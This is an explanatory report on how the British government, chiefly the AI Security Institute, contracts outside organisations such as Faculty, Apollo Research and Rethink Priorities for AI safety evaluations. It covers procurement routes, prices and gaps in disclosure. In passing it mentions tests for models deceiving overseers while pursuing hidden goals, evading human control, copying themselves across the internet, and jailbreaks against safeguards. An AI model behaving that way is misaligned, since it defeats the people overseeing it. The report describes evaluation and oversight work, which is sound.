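# The British government as client and partner of London's independent AI safety organisations

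## Who in the British government buys AI safety work, and which London organisations supply it?

Since 2023 the British government has paid outside organisations, many of them based in London, to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, study their dangers and advise officials about them. AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from AI, whether people use a system to cause the harm (with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example) or the system itself acts against its operators' wishes. The main buyer is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

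The main product in this market is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In spring 2026, AISI tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The models could finish it much faster, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May. Results like this measure ability under test conditions and don't show how the same model would fare against a company whose security staff were fighting back.

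### From Taskforce to Institute

AISI has had four names and two parent ministries in little more than three years, so anyone tracing its spending will find older contracts under earlier names. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.) The taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. At the time, DSIT employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had three years of it.

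In September 2023 the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and issued a progress report. By its own count, it had gathered researchers with more than fifty years of such experience between them in eleven weeks. It argued that the state should do this work because a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would end up grading themselves. The report also named outside groups the Taskforce would work with, including ARC Evals (a Californian nonprofit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities), the research organisation RAND, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Most of the groups were American, and none of the London organisations described below was on the list.

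Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised research to inform policy in Britain and abroad, and included both safety and security in its scope. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported the government as saying that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle insisted that its work would stay the same.

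On 22 July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other ministries. Responsibility for AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government on the prime minister's behalf, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Contracts from before that date therefore name DSIT as the buyer, even where AISI wanted the work and supervised it. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" to drive overall AI strategy. It is a separate body from the Taskforce of 2023.

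### What AISI does, and what it cannot do

AISI tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments on its findings, and conducts or funds research into remedies. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its then director (Beaumont 2025). The tests cover risks such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and models evading human control. A "red team" at the institute tries to get past models' safeguards, then gives the results to the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses. AISI also gives away software, most notably Inspect, a toolkit anyone can use to write and run evaluations.

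AISI's duties grew in the autumn of 2026. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI had begun working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At the end of November, AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's two directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks. Burnham in turn offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

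Sources differ on the size of the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The Indian Express reported a total workforce of roughly 100. The newspaper's figure most likely covers only the technical staff, in which case the total is higher. Both counts date from before the move to the Cabinet Office. By either count, AISI has grown a good deal since an early description put its technical staff at just over 30.

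AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, far less than AI companies offer. This probably gives it one reason to buy in skills it cannot hire, although many people have taken a pay cut to work there.

Despite its access, AISI cannot approve a model, ban one or order a company to hand one over. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Events in 2026 showed how important this dependence is. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest American models, and AISI did not resume its tests, including one of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, until October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

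Ministers have so far preferred to keep regulation outside AISI. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). MPs have since pushed for stronger powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop their development or release. The committee wants to give such powers to a separate regulator, which could delay or prohibit a release, with AISI supplying the technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

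### Contracts, grants and partnerships

Government money reaches outside groups in more than one way, and some announced relationships involve no money at all.

Under a contract, the government decides what it needs and a supplier delivers it for a price. By 2018, before the government had set up its AI safety bodies, the Home Office had paid the London firm now called Faculty £600,000 to build software that could recognise Islamic State propaganda videos, and the firm delivered a working tool.

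With a grant, the recipient proposes a project, the funder chooses among the proposals, and the recipient owes fewer fixed deliverables than under a contract. The main example at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects funded and a total fund of £27 million, to which other organisations contribute.

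A "partnership" is an announced working relationship that may or may not involve payment. In late 2025 AISI launched a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, under which the two share data and publish together. DeepMind is hardly a paid supplier to AISI in this case. The Taskforce's 2023 progress report also described its work with outside groups as "partnerships". One of these, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs new ways for the public to govern technology, was a secondment in which its two co-founders joined temporarily to help develop tests of AI's social effects. Such announcements show that two organisations intended to work together, but evidence that the government paid has to come from elsewhere, usually an award notice, the public record of a contract.

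### The other public buyers

Four other public bodies belong in the picture, though the evidence that they buy AI safety work from London's independent groups is much thinner.

The Home Office, the interior ministry, shares a criminal misuse team with AISI. The team's work includes studying how to stop offenders from making child sexual abuse images with AI. The ministry has also bought an AI propaganda detector from Faculty, a London firm, but that is quite different from testing frontier models.

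The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, works with AISI on assessing the risks of frontier AI. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million, brings the intelligence agencies together with universities and industry to study threats to and from AI systems. Its partners include the London-based Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for data science and AI, not an independent safety group. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that AISI would collaborate with both laboratories, but mentioned no purchases by either from London's safety organisations. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because defence and intelligence buyers may withhold details of their contracts.

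The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that ordinary funders might think too risky. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. ARIA's publicised awards went mostly to university teams and technical companies, so it is more a grant-maker to the wider field than a customer of the groups below.

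### The London organisations

Two of the London organisations evaluate AI systems. Apollo Research, which started in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, for example by pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It began as a nonprofit funded by philanthropic grants, and Rethink Priorities, an American charity, handled its finances. AI companies, including OpenAI, have since used it to test models before release. Advai is a private company that stress-tests AI systems to find the conditions in which they fail. It earns its income from this testing, and its main customers include defence and other government bodies. It has also raised money from investors.

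Faculty is a private consultancy, funded by its clients, and by far the largest of the group. It started in 2014, builds AI systems for public bodies and companies, and made forecasting software for the National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic. Safety testing for AISI is one of its many lines of business. In January 2026 the multinational consultancy Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty, which was independent when it won its government work but would not be after the sale.

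The policy institutes sell little and mainly try to change what governments do. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a nonprofit think tank, advises officials on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biology, and relies mostly on philanthropy. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how AI and data affect people and society. It is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity that set it up in 2018 and provides its core funding, so it can criticise the government bluntly. When ministers presented their AI security plans in October 2026, Nuala Polo, who leads the institute's work on British policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

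Two field-building nonprofits train people and give them somewhere to work. Arcadia Impact runs research and training programmes, and its engineers help maintain Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on AISI's Inspect software. One of its programmes is London AI Safety Research, or LASR Labs; the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research is also abbreviated to LASR. The London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, runs a shared office and research centre for small organisations, visiting researchers and training courses. Apollo was an early resident. Both nonprofits have relied mainly on philanthropic grants.

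### Where such groups get their money

These organisations usually get their money from philanthropy, governments and AI companies. The largest philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Governments buy services or award grants, in Britain mostly through AISI, whose budget the Treasury topped up again in October 2026. AI companies pay outsiders to test their models or to do research that interests the companies.

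Government, philanthropic and company funding also mix. The Alignment Project is a government scheme, but its backers include the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences as well as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A London researcher with one of its grants may be spending money from all three sources.

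## How does the government contract for this work?

AISI's researchers decide what they need, but until July 2026 a commercial team that DSIT shared with the energy ministry did the buying. That team could award a contract directly to a supplier of its choice, or invite bids from suppliers already on a government purchasing list. In late 2024 the team also hired companies to find other suppliers for AISI, and AISI opened a bounty scheme for people with good ideas for tests.

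After awarding a contract, DSIT had to publish a notice on Find a Tender, the official website for larger public contracts, or on Contracts Finder, which also lists smaller ones. It sometimes published the order form too, which sets the contract's terms.

### Direct awards

In a direct award, officials approach one supplier, agree the scope and price, and sign a contract. Rivals usually learn of it from the award notice, if at all. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governed such purchases until February 2025, therefore allowed direct awards only in listed cases. One, in Regulation 32, covered services that only one supplier could provide because competition was absent "for technical reasons". The buyer also had to have no reasonable alternative, and could not have caused the lack of competition by defining the requirement too narrowly.

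DSIT relied on this exception on 5 September 2023, when it gave Faculty a contract worth £487,325. The award notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, describes the work only as a link to "a unique capability Faculty have". It does not name the capability or list any deliverables. It gives price as the sole award criterion, although DSIT received only one tender.

Thirteen days later DSIT signed a £406,100 contract with the American firm Trail of Bits to develop evaluations of AI models' cyber abilities. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) repeats the sentence about a unique capability with the supplier's name changed. In February 2024 DSIT gave the same technical reason for buying test tasks from the American charity Rethink Priorities, in *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024). Each supplier may have had a skill that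 nobody else could offer, but a reused sentence is poor evidence of it. There is still a fair case for the early awards, because few organisations anywhere had built tests of dangerous abilities by September 2023, the Bletchley summit was two months away, and a full competition would probably have used up most of that time.

Direct awards can also grow without competition. DSIT first agreed to pay Rethink Priorities £155,011.76 for the test tasks, then extended the work to the end of March 2024 and raised the total to £232,517.64 (DSIT, 2024). A smaller contract with the same charity, for forecasting AI developments, rose from £44,134 to £66,201 (DSIT, 2024). Both increases were exactly 50 per cent, which was the cap the 2015 regulations set on some additions to existing contracts. Officials may have gone as far as they thought the rules allowed, or they may just have bought 50 per cent more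 time.

The supplier named on a contract notice isn't always the organisation that did the work. Apollo Research (2024) reported in May 2024 that AISI had contracted it to build evaluations of deceptive abilities, but there seems to be no award notice in Apollo's name. Rethink Priorities was Apollo's fiscal sponsor at the time, as Apollo explained when it launched, and a sponsor can sign contracts for the group it supports. The £155,011.76 contract matches Apollo's account in subject and timing, but no public document confirms the link, and Rethink Priorities also did its own AI research.

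A direct award is attractive to a small nonprofit because it needs no competitive bid and work can start quickly. Rethink Priorities, for example, began on 8 January 2024, more than five weeks before DSIT published the contract. But officials must already know the group and want what it does.

### Call-offs from a purchasing list

By autumn 2024, DSIT was buying outside work for AISI through RM6200, a purchasing system for AI services run by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency. RM6200 is a "dynamic purchasing system", which means any number of suppliers can join at any time if they meet some basic conditions.

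Each purchase then follows roughly the same steps. AISI writes a specification for the work. DSIT's buyers filter the list by category, such as "AI Discovery" or "Data and Analytics", and invite matching suppliers to bid. Bidders send in a technical proposal and a price, officials score them, and the winner signs a standard order form with the specification attached. A group that hasn't joined the list can't bid, and may never hear of the contest because DSIT doesn't have to advertise it publicly.

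The procurement categories suit buyers of software better than buyers of safety research. When DSIT (2025) commissioned RAND Europe to study AI risks in critical national infrastructure, the filters it chose included "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots".

In July 2025 this route produced a contract that differed from Faculty's about as much as the system allows. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), AISI wanted a partner for research and evaluations on AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously.

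| | Faculty | Rethink Priorities UK |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 5 September 2023 | 1 July 2025 |
| Route | Direct award under Regulation 32 | Call-off from RM6200 |
| Bids | 1 | 18, of which 13 came from small or medium-sized organisations |
| Scoring | Price only | Quality 70, price 20, social value 10 |
| Value before VAT | £487,325 | £2.5 million, rising to at most £5 million |
| Supplier's listed address | London | Eastbourne |

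"Social value" means wider benefits such as local jobs or lower emissions. The weights favour expertise over a low price. DSIT did not publish its formula for scoring price, but under a common one the cheapest bid gets all 20 marks and a bid at twice that price gets 10. A supplier could then charge double the lowest price and still win by earning 11 more of the 70 quality marks.

Officials used the same legal label on both notices, for a contract awarded without a prior public call for competition. That label is an unreliable measure of uncontested awards, because it also covers a contest with 18 bidders. The number of bids is a better guide to competition, and it varies a lot between call-offs. For a contract worth up to £5 million to supply participants for AISI's studies, DSIT (2025) received two bids and chose Prolific, which recruits research participants online.

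It is less clear who does the work on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Rethink Priorities UK, the charity's British arm, lists an address on the south coast, but its researchers may work elsewhere. The charity has shown an interest in incubating new AI groups, so the contract could in principle support teams beyond its own staff. But DSIT recorded that it had not awarded the contract to a consortium, and it named no subcontractor.

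A London group may still have a share of the July 2025 contract as a subcontractor, though there is no public evidence that one does. The award notices described here have no place for subcontractors' names. The order form from DSIT (2024) for Faculty's survey of AI safeguards over the winter of 2024–25 does list two, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa.

### What a supplier signs up to

Organisations pay for their bids whether or not they win. Seventeen wrote losing proposals for the July 2025 contract and got nothing from DSIT. The department does not publish their names or scores, so outsiders can't tell how many were London nonprofits or what they spent on bidding.

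Winning bidders can still face delays, as an earlier order placed with Rethink Priorities shows. It was for "capture the flag" evaluations, in which a model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Bids closed on 22 August 2024, but the work did not officially start until 3 December, 103 days later, and the parties did not sign until 12 December. In the order form, DSIT (2024) blamed delays in contracting and added a break clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, with a month's notice.

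A charity with little money in reserve would find these terms hard to plan around. It would have to keep its specialists available for more than three months without income from the job, start work before the contract was signed, and accept that the work might end after four months. In this case the contract continued past that point, and the award notice from DSIT (2025) gives 30 September 2025 as its end date.

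Other suppliers worked to the same calendar. The contracts with Smarter Society and Capgemini, described below, both ended on 31 March 2025, as did Faculty's safeguards survey. Capgemini had just over three months for its work.

Insurance looks like less of an obstacle. DSIT asked for £5 million of employers' liability cover but accepted $2 million from Rethink Priorities, which contracted as an American organisation. British law already requires most employers to hold at least £5 million, so DSIT's request would add little to the costs of a London nonprofit with staff.

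Payment terms matter more. In an order from December 2024, DSIT (2024) agreed to pay Faculty monthly in arrears, and Faculty had to cover computing costs up to a fixed limit, above which DSIT would reimburse it. A consultancy of Faculty's size can wait to be paid. Apollo aimed to keep at least six months' running costs in reserve, and Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) put its average reserve at nine months. Apollo could probably have managed a month or two of arrears, but a delay like the one before the capture-the-flag contract would have used up a third of its average reserve if it had no other income.

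The same order gave AISI ownership of everything Faculty developed under it. Faculty may reuse the work indefinitely, but must tell AISI beforehand, and AISI can refuse with reasonable justification. A consultancy may not mind this much, but for a research nonprofit that wants to build on its own tests for other clients, such a term could be a bigger problem than being paid a month late.

### Buying through intermediaries

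In autumn 2024, AISI wanted many more evaluations than it could write or buy one by one, so DSIT paid other companies to deal with the suppliers.

Smarter Society, a small company with a London address, won a contract worth £2.3 million (DSIT, 2025) to administer a fund for outside evaluations. AISI hoped the fund would "massively increase" the number of tests it had, including tests of whether models comply with harmful requests and whether users can get around their refusals. Bids closed on 9 October 2024, and DSIT awarded the contract 12 days later.

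Capgemini, a multinational consultancy, became AISI's "Strategic Business Partner" that December for £1.875 million. DSIT (2025) explained that AISI needed a company that could work quickly and flexibly, and that it wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to help develop evaluations. DSIT was therefore paying a large consultancy partly to help create the supply of small specialists that AISI would need later.

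There are good reasons to buy through an intermediary. A government commercial team may need weeks or months to place a contract of any size, and few officials would want to do that for a test worth a few thousand pounds. A nonprofit that deals with an intermediary might also avoid the full government order form, although the intermediary could pass on some of its terms.

Under this arrangement, the public cannot see where all the money goes. DSIT named Smarter Society and Capgemini as the suppliers, but not the people and organisations that built the tests. It also did not say how the £4.2 million was split between the intermediaries' fees and the builders, or whether the Capgemini figure included the partners' pay. A London nonprofit that received some of this money would not appear as a supplier in the government's contract records, and its own accounts might list the income under the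 intermediary's name, if at all. Any total of government spending on London's safety groups that relies on award notices is therefore likely to be too low, by an amount nobody can work out.

### The bounty scheme

AISI also bought evaluations from individuals, who would be unlikely to win a contract. In late 2024 it invited designs for tests of what AI models can do on their own, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also wanted "agent scaffolds", the tools and instructions that help a model carry out long tasks, because a model tested without them may look weaker than it is.

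Applicants to the scheme first submitted a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 towards computing costs and had until 15 March 2025 to build and submit the test. AISI expected to pay £100–200 for each hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. It moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected.

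Applying took little effort, and AISI offered to match applicants who had similar ideas. But builders carried nearly all the risk, because AISI paid the bounty itself only if the finished test met its criteria. At £100 to £200 an hour, £15,000 buys between 75 and 150 hours of work, so a nonprofit would need several successful tasks a year to pay for one researcher. The scheme therefore suited people with another income better than organisations with staff to pay.

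Smarter Society's fund may have paid these bounties. It ran from October 2024 to the end of March 2025, almost the same months as the scheme, and shared its purpose of adding outside tests to AISI's collection. But neither DSIT nor AISI has published a document connecting the fund to the scheme, and AISI has not listed the winners alongside the scheme's rules.

### What the Procurement Act 2023 changed

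Since 24 February 2025, the Procurement Act 2023 has required a department that plans a direct award above the financial threshold to first publish a "transparency notice" giving its reasons.

AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, and it wanted the Montreal research institute Mila to hire the report's writers for £720,000. Officials gave several paragraphs of reasons in DSIT's transparency notice of 23 April 2025, *International Resource* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads Mila, chaired the report by ministerial appointment. Officials argued that the writers should answer to him and that only a contract with his own institute would achieve this. Their argument is open to dispute, but DSIT offered none when it chose Faculty.

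The new procedure also took time. DSIT had hoped to sign as early as 1 May, but the award notice, also titled DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), did not come out until 19 May. It opened a standstill period of eight working days, during which other suppliers could challenge the decision. The contract could not be signed before 2 June, 40 days after the transparency notice. A large institute can cope with such a delay more easily than a group of ten people can.

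The Act also requires a conflicts assessment. Under the 2015 rules a buyer had to take suitable steps against conflicts of interest. Now it must also write down any actual or potential conflicts and what it will do about them, keep that document up to date, and confirm in its notices that it has done so. For the Mila contract, DSIT confirmed that it had prepared or revised an assessment, but it did not publish the document, so outsiders don't know what officials concluded. That is a pity, because the close tie between Bengio and Mila was the main reason for the award and an obvious thing for the assessment to examine.

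The reform has a large gap for AISI's purchases because the Act left existing purchasing systems, including RM6200, under the old rules. After the new law took effect, DSIT used RM6200 for contracts with Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025, Prolific in August and RAND Europe in December. It published the first two on the old forms, which have no line for a conflicts assessment. An evaluator that also works for AI companies could win a call-off contract without any public confirmation that its conflicts had been assessed.

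### How complete is the public record?

The 2015 regulations normally gave a buyer 30 days after awarding a contract to send its award notice. For contracts awarded through a dynamic purchasing system, the buyer could instead group the notices by quarter and send them within 30 days of the quarter's end. DSIT has met these deadlines inconsistently.

| Supplier | Awarded or signed | Published | Gap |
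|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 18 September 2023 | 6 October 2023 | 18 days |
| Rethink Priorities (test tasks) | 1 January 2024 | 15 February 2024 | 45 days |
| Smarter Society | 21 October 2024 | 9 October 2025 | 353 days |
| Rethink Priorities (capture the flag) | 3 December 2024 | 2 October 2025 | 303 days |
| Capgemini | 19 December 2024 | 6 January 2025 | 18 days |
| Rethink Priorities UK | 1 July 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 2 days |
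| Prolific | 21 August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 28 days |

Most of the gaps are short, but the two long ones are serious because both contracts had ended before the public could read about them. Even with quarterly grouping, DSIT should have sent the Smarter Society notice by the end of January 2025, while the fund was still running. The two late notices came out a week apart in October 2025, which suggests that someone was clearing a backlog and that DSIT had not singled out these contracts for secrecy. Seven contracts are too few to show how often this happens, and the table would not include any contract whose notice DSIT never published.

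Mistakes in the notices make contracts harder to find. DSIT published the Prolific contract under the title "5000000", and DSIT (2024) gave a purchase of biology evaluations for AISI the title "235084". On another AI notice, DSIT (2025) entered the price as the title. Officials filed the capture-the-flag contract under "Surveillance system" and misspelled the supplier as "Rethinks Priorities". They also listed Trail of Bits, an American firm, as a London company. A search for London suppliers would return that firm and miss a contract that Apollo may have carried out under its sponsor's name.

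DSIT valued the contract for the capture-the-flag work at £545,000 in its notice, but the order form has an estimate of £817,500 for first-year charges. The notice probably covers only the first four months, because the order form gives the term as four months plus two, and £817,500 is exactly one and a half times £545,000. DSIT has not published the final amount it paid.

For other contracts, the order form is the less informative document. In its December 2024 order from Faculty, DSIT blacked out the subject, the price, and the start and end dates. It justified redacting the dates by citing Section 40 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects personal information.

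## What has the government bought from London organisations, and at what price?

Since July 2023 the government has published at least 25 awards for outside research and testing on behalf of AISI or the earlier Taskforce, worth up to £21.9 million in all. London suppliers won £5.8 million of this. Faculty and Advai, the two London firms that test AI systems, together won just under £2 million. No London AI safety nonprofit appears among the suppliers, although Apollo Research and Arcadia Impact say they have worked for AISI under contract.

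In the table, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The table gives the higher figure where DSIT later raised the value of a contract.

| Supplier | Base | Purpose | Dates | Value | Route |
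|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | New York | Cyber evaluations | 24 Jul–21 Aug 2023 | £164,700 | Call-off |
| Faculty | London | AI safety research | 5 Sep–3 Nov 2023 | £487,325 | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | New York | Cyber evaluations | 18 Sep–30 Oct 2023 | £406,100 | Direct award |
| Advai | London | AI safety research | 25 Sep–20 Nov 2023 | £122,870 | Direct award |
| Gryphon Scientific | Maryland | AI in the life sciences | Oct 2023 | £52,776 | Not stated |
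| Trail of Bits | New York | Evaluating safeguards | Signed 1 Jan 2024 | £255,600 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | United States | Test tasks | 8 Jan–31 Mar 2024 | £232,518 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | United States | Forecasting AI developments | 2024 | £66,201 | Direct award |
| Faculty | London | Jailbreaks, phishing, biological data | 11 Jan–11 Apr 2024 | £1,054,475 | Direct award |
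| Gryphon Scientific | Maryland | Analysis and research | 15 Jan–8 Apr 2024 | £392,487 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | United States | Cyber evaluations, safeguards | 1 Feb–25 Apr 2024 | £293,151 | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | San Francisco | Biology evaluations | 5 Feb–1 Apr 2024 | £235,084 | Direct award |
| Deloitte | London | Biology and chemistry benchmarks | Signed 2 Jul 2024 | £400,000 | Call-off |
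| Imperial College Projects | London | Uplift study in a laboratory | Aug 2024 | £210,281 | Call-off |
| Pattern Labs | United States | New attacks and defences | From 17 Sep 2024 | About £460,000 | Not stated |
| Smarter Society | London | Running a fund for evaluations | 21 Oct 2024–31 Mar 2025 | £2,300,000 | Call-off |
| Faculty | London | Mapping attacks on safeguards | 11 Nov 2024–31 Mar 2025 | £298,630 | Call-off |
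| Rethink Priorities | United States | Capture-the-flag evaluations | 3 Dec 2024–30 Sep 2025 | £545,000 | Call-off |
| Capgemini | Woking | Finding evaluation suppliers | 19 Dec 2024–31 Mar 2025 | £1,875,000 | Call-off |
| Deloitte | London | Chemistry benchmarks | Signed 10 Feb 2025 | £950,000 | Open competition |
| Mila | Montreal | International AI Safety Report | Jun 2025–Mar 2026 | £720,000 | Direct award |
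| Rethink Priorities UK | Eastbourne | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | Signed 1 Jul 2025 | Up to £5,000,000 | Call-off |
| Prolific | Delaware | Recruiting study participants | Signed 21 Aug 2025 | £5,000,000 | Call-off |
| SaferAI | Paris | Review of AISI's risk methods | Signed 2 Oct 2025 | £63,543 | Direct award |
| RAND Europe | Cambridge | Risks to critical infrastructure | 5 Jan–6 Jul 2026 | £348,959 | Call-off |

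The entries come from official notices, with three exceptions. Gryphon's first contract comes from Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, a page of collected contract data. The trade news site PublicTechnology reported Pattern Labs' second contract. Stotles' *Human Uplift Studies* gives the supplier and price of the laboratory study.

The table leaves out contracts that keep AISI running. Arcanum, a Welsh security firm, received a £150,000 contract to check up to 20 of AISI's applications a year for weaknesses (Find Tender's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024)). Avella Security received one in June 2026 for security and programme support, but Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026) doesn't include a price.

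Two research contracts are also missing because their suppliers are unconfirmed. One, worth £88,000, was for cyber evaluations and ran from 4 to 18 September 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023). It probably went to Trail of Bits, whose next contract has the same description and began the day this one ended. The other, worth £692,955, is for studies of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks (Contracts Finder, 2025). Together they would add about 4 per cent to the total.

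### One Faculty award with two notices

DSIT published two notices on 13 November 2024 for a single Faculty contract worth £298,630. The earlier notice on Contracts Finder (2024) is marked as replaced the same day, and both versions give the same award date (16 October), contract dates, price and company number. In the Contracts Finder (2024) replacement, DSIT described the work more fully, used Faculty's legal name and raised the top of the value range from £600,000 to £900,000.

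Faculty's first contract also appears twice, on Contracts Finder (2023) and on Find a Tender, because DSIT used both websites. Counting each award once gives a total of £1,840,430 (£487,325 + £1,054,475 + £298,630). Adding up every search result would give £2.63 million, 43 per cent too much.

### London's share and America's

| Supplier's base | Awards added together | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
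| London | Faculty £1,840,430 + Advai £122,870 + Deloitte £1,350,000 + Imperial £210,281 + Smarter Society £2,300,000 | £5,823,581 | 27% |
| United States | Trail of Bits £826,400 + Gryphon £445,263 + Pattern Labs £753,151 + FutureHouse £235,084 + Rethink Priorities £843,719 + Prolific £5,000,000 | £8,103,617 | 37% |
| Elsewhere in Britain | Capgemini £1,875,000 + Rethink Priorities UK £5,000,000 + RAND Europe £348,959 | £7,223,959 | 33% |
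| Other countries | Mila £720,000 + SaferAI £63,543 | £783,543 | 4% |
| All | | £21,934,700 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The American total exceeds London's only because of one contract, which DSIT signed with Prolific Research USA Inc, a Delaware company, according to Find a Tender (2025). Prolific started in Britain, and without this contract the American total drops to £3.1 million, little more than half of London's. The £5 million for Rethink Priorities UK is also uncertain, because it is the maximum value of a contract that DSIT first valued at £2.5 million.

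A comparison up to spring 2024 avoids both problems, because nearly all the contracts in that period were direct awards to specialists. American suppliers received a little over £2 million and London ones £1.66 million, or roughly 45 per cent of the combined total. The early Taskforce therefore didn't neglect London, but it relied heavily on one firm there, Faculty, which received £1.54 million.

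Since then, most of the government's spending on London organisations has gone to ones that few people would call AI safety groups. Deloitte, the accountancy and consulting firm, won two contracts worth £1.35 million in total to write tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It won the first against three other bidders. Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes automated benchmarks covering models' full range of relevant abilities. The second was an open competition with three bidders. In Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), DSIT asked for questions, marking schemes and human experts to attempt the tasks and mark the answers. DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract the laboratory work, 9 per cent of the total.

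Imperial College Projects won the contract for the laboratory study, a randomised controlled trial. AISI wanted to know whether language models make synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, accessible to people without training. Groups with different amounts of biology experience were to attempt a practical task. The study cost less than a quarter of Deloitte's second contract. That's good value for evidence of what people can do with a model's help, which written benchmarks measure only indirectly.

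### What a week of work cost

The notices give no staff numbers, but their dates allow a rough comparison of prices.

| Contract | Length | Price per week |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, summer 2023 | 4 weeks | £41,000 |
| Faculty, autumn 2023 | 8.4 weeks | £58,000 |
| Trail of Bits, autumn 2023 | 6 weeks | £68,000 |
| Advai, autumn 2023 | 8 weeks | £15,000 |
| Faculty, early 2024 | 13 weeks | £81,000 |
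| Gryphon Scientific, early 2024 | 12 weeks | £33,000 |
| FutureHouse, early 2024 | 8 weeks | £29,000 |
| Faculty, winter 2024–25 | 20 weeks | £15,000 |
| RAND Europe, 2026 | 26 weeks | £13,000 |

Faculty's weekly price in 2023 was between Trail of Bits' two prices, so it doesn't look out of line. Its early 2024 contract is the most expensive in the table. The £1,054,475 would have paid 29 people at AISI's £145,000 salary ceiling for the same 13 weeks, before employment costs. Faculty also had to cover overheads and make a profit, but this was still a lot of money for 13 weeks.

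Faculty's weekly price had fallen more than 80 per cent by the following winter. The move from direct awards to call-offs may have lowered it, or the later job may have needed fewer people. DSIT has not published enough to tell these explanations apart.

Contracts with two American suppliers grew by 50 per cent after signing. Gryphon's rose from $334,523 to $501,785 (Contracts Finder, 2024) and Pattern Labs' from £195,434 to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Two of Rethink Priorities' contracts also grew by 50 per cent. Because four contracts with three suppliers rose by the same proportion, officials were probably buying as much extra work as they thought the rules allowed. Faculty's and Advai's notices show no such increases.

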